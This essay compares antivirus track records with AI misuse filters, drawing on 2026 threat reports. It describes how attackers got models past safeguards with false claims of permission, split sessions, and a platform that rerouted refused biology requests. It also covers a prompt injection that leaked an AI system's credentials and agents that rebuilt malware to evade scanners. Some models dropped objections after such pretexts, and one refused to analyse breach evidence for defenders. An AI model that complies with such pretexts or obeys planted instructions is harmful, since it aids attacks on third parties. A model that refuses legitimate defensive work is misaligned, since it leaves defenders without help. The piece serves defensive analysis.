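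The security company SurfRight made a larger comparison in late 2009, when its online scanner examined the computers of 107,435 users. It found infections on 32% of those with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of those without. If the software caused the whole difference, it prevented about 30% of infections, far fewer than laboratory detection rates suggest. But people who suspect an infection are more likely to run an extra scan, and people who install antivirus software may differ from others in how they use their computers.

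In the Montreal study, users' behaviour seemed to affect their risk. Participants who installed more applications were more likely to encounter malware. Surprisingly, computer experts were also more likely to encounter it, although only nine participants qualified as experts. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, again report a correlation with expertise, as well as with heavy network use and file sharing. Two customers with the same scanner can therefore face very different risks.

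The team estimated that a comparison between products would need at least 200 participants per product. A laboratory could run a similar trial on its filter more cheaply, by randomly assigning accounts to slightly different thresholds and comparing how much abuse it later found in each group.

### What attackers typed

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs from computers on which attackers had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Its report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports no encoded requests or similarly sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some attackers called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Others split it between sessions, or wrote a standing permission into the notes that the tool reads at the start of each session.

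One attacker asked a model for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model supplied the basic tool and began to object only after the attacker mentioned Android televisions. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. Another attacker planned to email tens of millions of people about an account that many of them had never opened. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but dropped its objection when the attacker claimed the addresses came from an old website of theirs. Some models resisted longer. One asked for a bug bounty page or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems.

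Malware authors paid for testing and crypting because scanners would otherwise have stopped them. These attackers often needed only a sentence claiming permission, so they worked less on disguises than the antivirus record had suggested. Nick Biasini of Talos gave a reason in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026): models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Those people make the same requests as criminals, and a filter cannot check a claim of permission.

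The logs are good evidence that simple pretexts work, but we can't tell from them how often. They came from attackers careless enough to expose them, and a successful project probably leaves more evidence than one abandoned after a refusal. Talos also doesn't count the refused requests or distinguish the models' own refusals from blocks by the filters around them.

How much AI helped attackers depended heavily on their skill. Novices produced crude tools they couldn't improve, while experts built systems that searched for unknown vulnerabilities. A French-speaking attacker with skills between these extremes used AI to turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into a tool for stealing passwords and source code. The attacker's target list contained 9,180 servers, and the stolen data came from 54 of them.

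### What the laboratories caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they are not typical misuse. The filters had their clearest effect in biology. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used two of Anthropic's weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help.

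In another case, a filter blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer whatever Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude.

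Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable 5 came out only in June, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

Other Claude models did help attackers, including a Russian espionage group that targeted Ukrainian and European governments. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Scan4you's customers had to do much of this work themselves. So a language model whose safeguards fail can also make antivirus software less effective.

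A refusal may not end an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages.

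The attackers that laboratories catch seem to be getting more dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. The score adds points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar trend, with attackers moving from basic prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

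### Many small harms or one catastrophe

The same filter can be very effective against one kind of risk and nearly useless against another. Suppose 10,000 people each make one casual attempt to misuse a model, every success does the same small amount of harm, and the filter stops 95% of attempts. About 500 attempts succeed, so the filter prevents 95% of the harm.

Now suppose that ten skilled groups want help with an attack that would be catastrophic, and that getting past the filter once is enough. If a group makes seven independent attempts against the same filter, its chance of success is

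1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 30%

and the chance that at least one of the ten groups succeeds is

1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

To bring the second figure below 10%, the company would have to cut each group's chance of success to about 1%. Even if it deterred nine of the ten groups, the last would still have a 30% chance. The calculation assumes the groups work independently. If they all relied on the same jailbreak, they would tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success would be lower, but several catastrophes might happen at once.

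Spam, crude scams and simple malware resemble the first case. Biological weapons resemble the second, although an attacker who needs repeated help has to get past the safeguards many times. Cyberattacks fall in between, because most do limited damage and a few do a lot. Anthropic describes one breach of a software provider that exposed the data of about 200 of its customers. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that apparently reached only small audiences.

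The number of victims can also vary widely between attackers. One Chinese studio in Anthropic's report ran more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A filter that stopped 95% of scammers but missed this studio would remove much less than 95% of the harm. The harm from malware is similarly uneven. Most of what the scanner missed in Montreal was adware or other unwanted software, while malware that a single Scan4you customer tested cost one retailer about $292 million.

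### What else protected computers

Several other changes made computers safer without relying on recognising malware. Automatic patching closes the flaws that malware uses. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread between computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A computer with the patch was safe from that method of attack even if its scanner could not recognise WannaCry.

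A cryptographic signature lets the operating system check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. App stores also review programs before publishing them. Phones isolate programs from each other, so a malicious game can't encrypt photos that it has no permission to open. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004 and has included a full antivirus scanner since Windows 8 in 2012.

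Attackers can evade some of these measures too. The dating-app studio gave its apps an interface that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, much as some malware does nothing harmful while it runs in a sandbox. It also varied the code so that the stores wouldn't recognise the apps as related.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues recall that in the early 2000s, worms infected large parts of the internet within hours through open network ports, with almost no human involvement. By 2013, most infections required a user to open or install something. Firewalls and patches probably account for much of the change, since they block infection through open ports. But criminals' aims and methods were changing in the same years, so it is hard to say how much each measure contributed.

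Comparisons between operating systems have a similar problem. An earlier study of broadband customers by Carlinet and colleagues, which the Montreal team cites, found that using Windows was a major risk factor for infection. However,

infections per computer = attacks that reach it × share of attacks that succeed

Criminals wrote most of their malware for the most common system, so Windows computers probably faced more attacks, regardless of how easy they were to infect. The risk of infection also depended on location. In a European survey covering 2010, the share of users who reported a virus infection was in the low twenties in Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, but 40% or more in many Eastern European countries. That gap is larger than the one SurfRight found between protected and unprotected computers.

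The most convincing evidence comes from an update Microsoft distributed in February 2011, which stopped older versions of Windows from automatically starting programs on USB sticks. Infections by malware that relied on this feature then fell sharply. Most of the users, computers and scanners were the same as before, so the update was probably the main cause.

Building a scanner into Windows mainly helped people who would not have installed one. SurfRight's figures suggest the benefit was modest. About 27% of the computers had no up-to-date scanner, and 36% of all computers were infected. If protecting that 27% had lowered their infection rate to that of the others, the overall infection rate would have fallen only to 32%.

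### Limits on what an agent can do

Limiting what an agent can do, whatever it reads, is the counterpart of isolating programs. For example, the bank's assistant might read an email with hidden instructions to send account details to a stranger. The bank can restrict each session to the account of the customer who wrote, and allow replies only to the address in its records. Even if the model followed the instructions, the bank's software would block it from accessing another account or sending the message.

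Suppose the bank receives 5,000 such emails a year and its filter misses one in 1,000, so five get through. If the assistant can open all 200,000 accounts, any one of those five could expose every customer. If each session can open only one account, the five together can expose at most five customers, so the restriction limits the damage from attacks the filter misses.

In one case from Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed. The system handed over its credentials, including keys for several providers' models. The criminal then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. A filter might have caught the first instructions, but keeping valuable keys out of the testing system would have protected them even if the filter had failed.

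Restricting an agent's actions also makes it less useful. A bank's assistant that can reply only to the customer can't forward a complaint to an insurer. The bank could ask an employee to approve unusual actions, but employees who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

Such limits do little when the agent's owner is the attacker. The French-speaking attacker in Talos's logs had pre-approved 121 kinds of command for an AI tool, many of them useful for checking stolen passwords. A model provider needs other safeguards against such users.

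Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* recommends that software outside the model check for false claims of permission before providing a sensitive tool. (Convective builds AI systems for businesses, so it has an interest in this advice.) For example, a security firm's agent might be able to test a website only if the firm's records contained a signed contract with the site's owner. This would work well inside one firm, but a company like OpenAI or Anthropic has no general register of who may attack which systems.

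### Checking who is asking

Identity checks, like signed software, rely on knowing who is responsible instead of judging every item by its content. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Two of its cases involved researchers who redesigned toxins, apparently to develop medicines. The filters target known biological weapons, so by design they let most of this work through. The text alone was not enough to establish whether the researchers wanted a medicine or a poison.

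The same report describes several ways around an identity check. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. A reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. Another criminal sent victims to copies of verification websites and took over their sessions after they completed genuine identity checks. Anthropic doesn't say this criminal used the method to access AI models, but it could work there too.

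Checks can still raise the price of access. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises a Google report that the price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Stricter checks and bans may have made accounts scarcer, but growing demand could also have raised the price. A higher price might discourage a crude scam but is unlikely to stop a well-funded group planning a catastrophe.

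For that kind of group, a provider also needs to notice suspicious use after the check. Anthropic argues that this requires keeping some records of what customers do. The chikungunya platform had avoided such record-keeping by using a service that stored no data, so verifying the account holder would have revealed little about the scientists behind it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

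A developer can also try to make the model less capable of causing harm by removing dangerous material from the training text, hoping that the model never learns harmful skills. The nearest equivalent in Windows is the removal of a feature that malware used and few customers missed, such as automatically starting programs from USB sticks.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but its score was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

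To see what the difference might mean in an attack, suppose the attacker needs five steps, each as difficult as an average task on the test. If the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing all five is 0.905<sup>5</sup>, or 61%, before the removal and 0.81<sup>5</sup>, or 35%, after it. But if the weakened model can try each failed step once more, with the same chance of success, its overall chance rises to

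(1 − 0.19<sup>2</sup>)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%

A second try would help less if the model failed because it lacked a particular fact, though the attacker might be able to supply that fact from a website or a manual.

This method is probably hard to apply to hacking because hacking uses so much ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it has most of what it needs to exploit the bug. Removal should work better for specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need and that the model can't easily work out from the rest of its training. In biology, though, vaccine researchers may need some of the knowledge that would be removed.

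Unlike a filter, the removal still has an effect after the model leaves its developer's servers. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on November 4 (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter, but would have to restore the missing knowledge, for example by training the model further on hacking material. That takes more work than switching off a filter, though a skilled group could probably do it.

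### The attacker's choice of model

An attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and does not refuse. In one of Talos's cases, a Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the attacker switched to one without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The attacker's agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users from one app.

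This limits how much harm any one company's filter can prevent. Let H<sub>1</sub> be the expected harm if attackers can freely use the company's model, and H<sub>0</sub> the expected harm if they must use the best alternative. Even a perfect filter prevents at most

H<sub>1</sub> − H<sub>0</sub>

If attacks would succeed 40% of the time with the company's model and 35% with a downloadable one, a perfect filter would lower the success rate by only five percentage points. If attacks with the downloadable model would succeed only 5% of the time, the same filter would lower the success rate by 35 points. Filters are most valuable for abilities that only the best-protected models have. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so a filter on a new ability may protect the public mainly during those months. Software companies can use that time to find and patch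 flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

The difference between models seems to matter to attackers. Talos's logs came mostly from commercial models, according to Axios, even though attackers could have downloaded a free one and avoided having to work around refusals. Some stole access to commercial models. They presumably expected better results or found the hosted tools easier to use, so losing access would hinder them. The bird flu researcher was considerably worse off having to use Anthropic's weaker models.

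Strict filters slow down defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a breach in July 2026, the main commercial model used by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, refused to analyse evidence of the attack. A company deciding how strict to make its filter should count only the harm that attackers couldn't do equally well with another model. But if every company did this, all of them might loosen their filters, and each would be right that attackers had alternatives. Common minimum standards would help here among commercial providers, but not with models that people have already downloaded.

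Protecting the targets helps whichever model attackers use. A server patched against React2Shell is safe from tools that exploit that flaw, whether Claude or a downloaded model wrote them. Biasini advises companies to record what AI agents do on their networks and to set up decoy systems that attackers' agents will try to break into. An agent that works through thousands of targets with little human attention may be especially likely to mistake a decoy for a real system.
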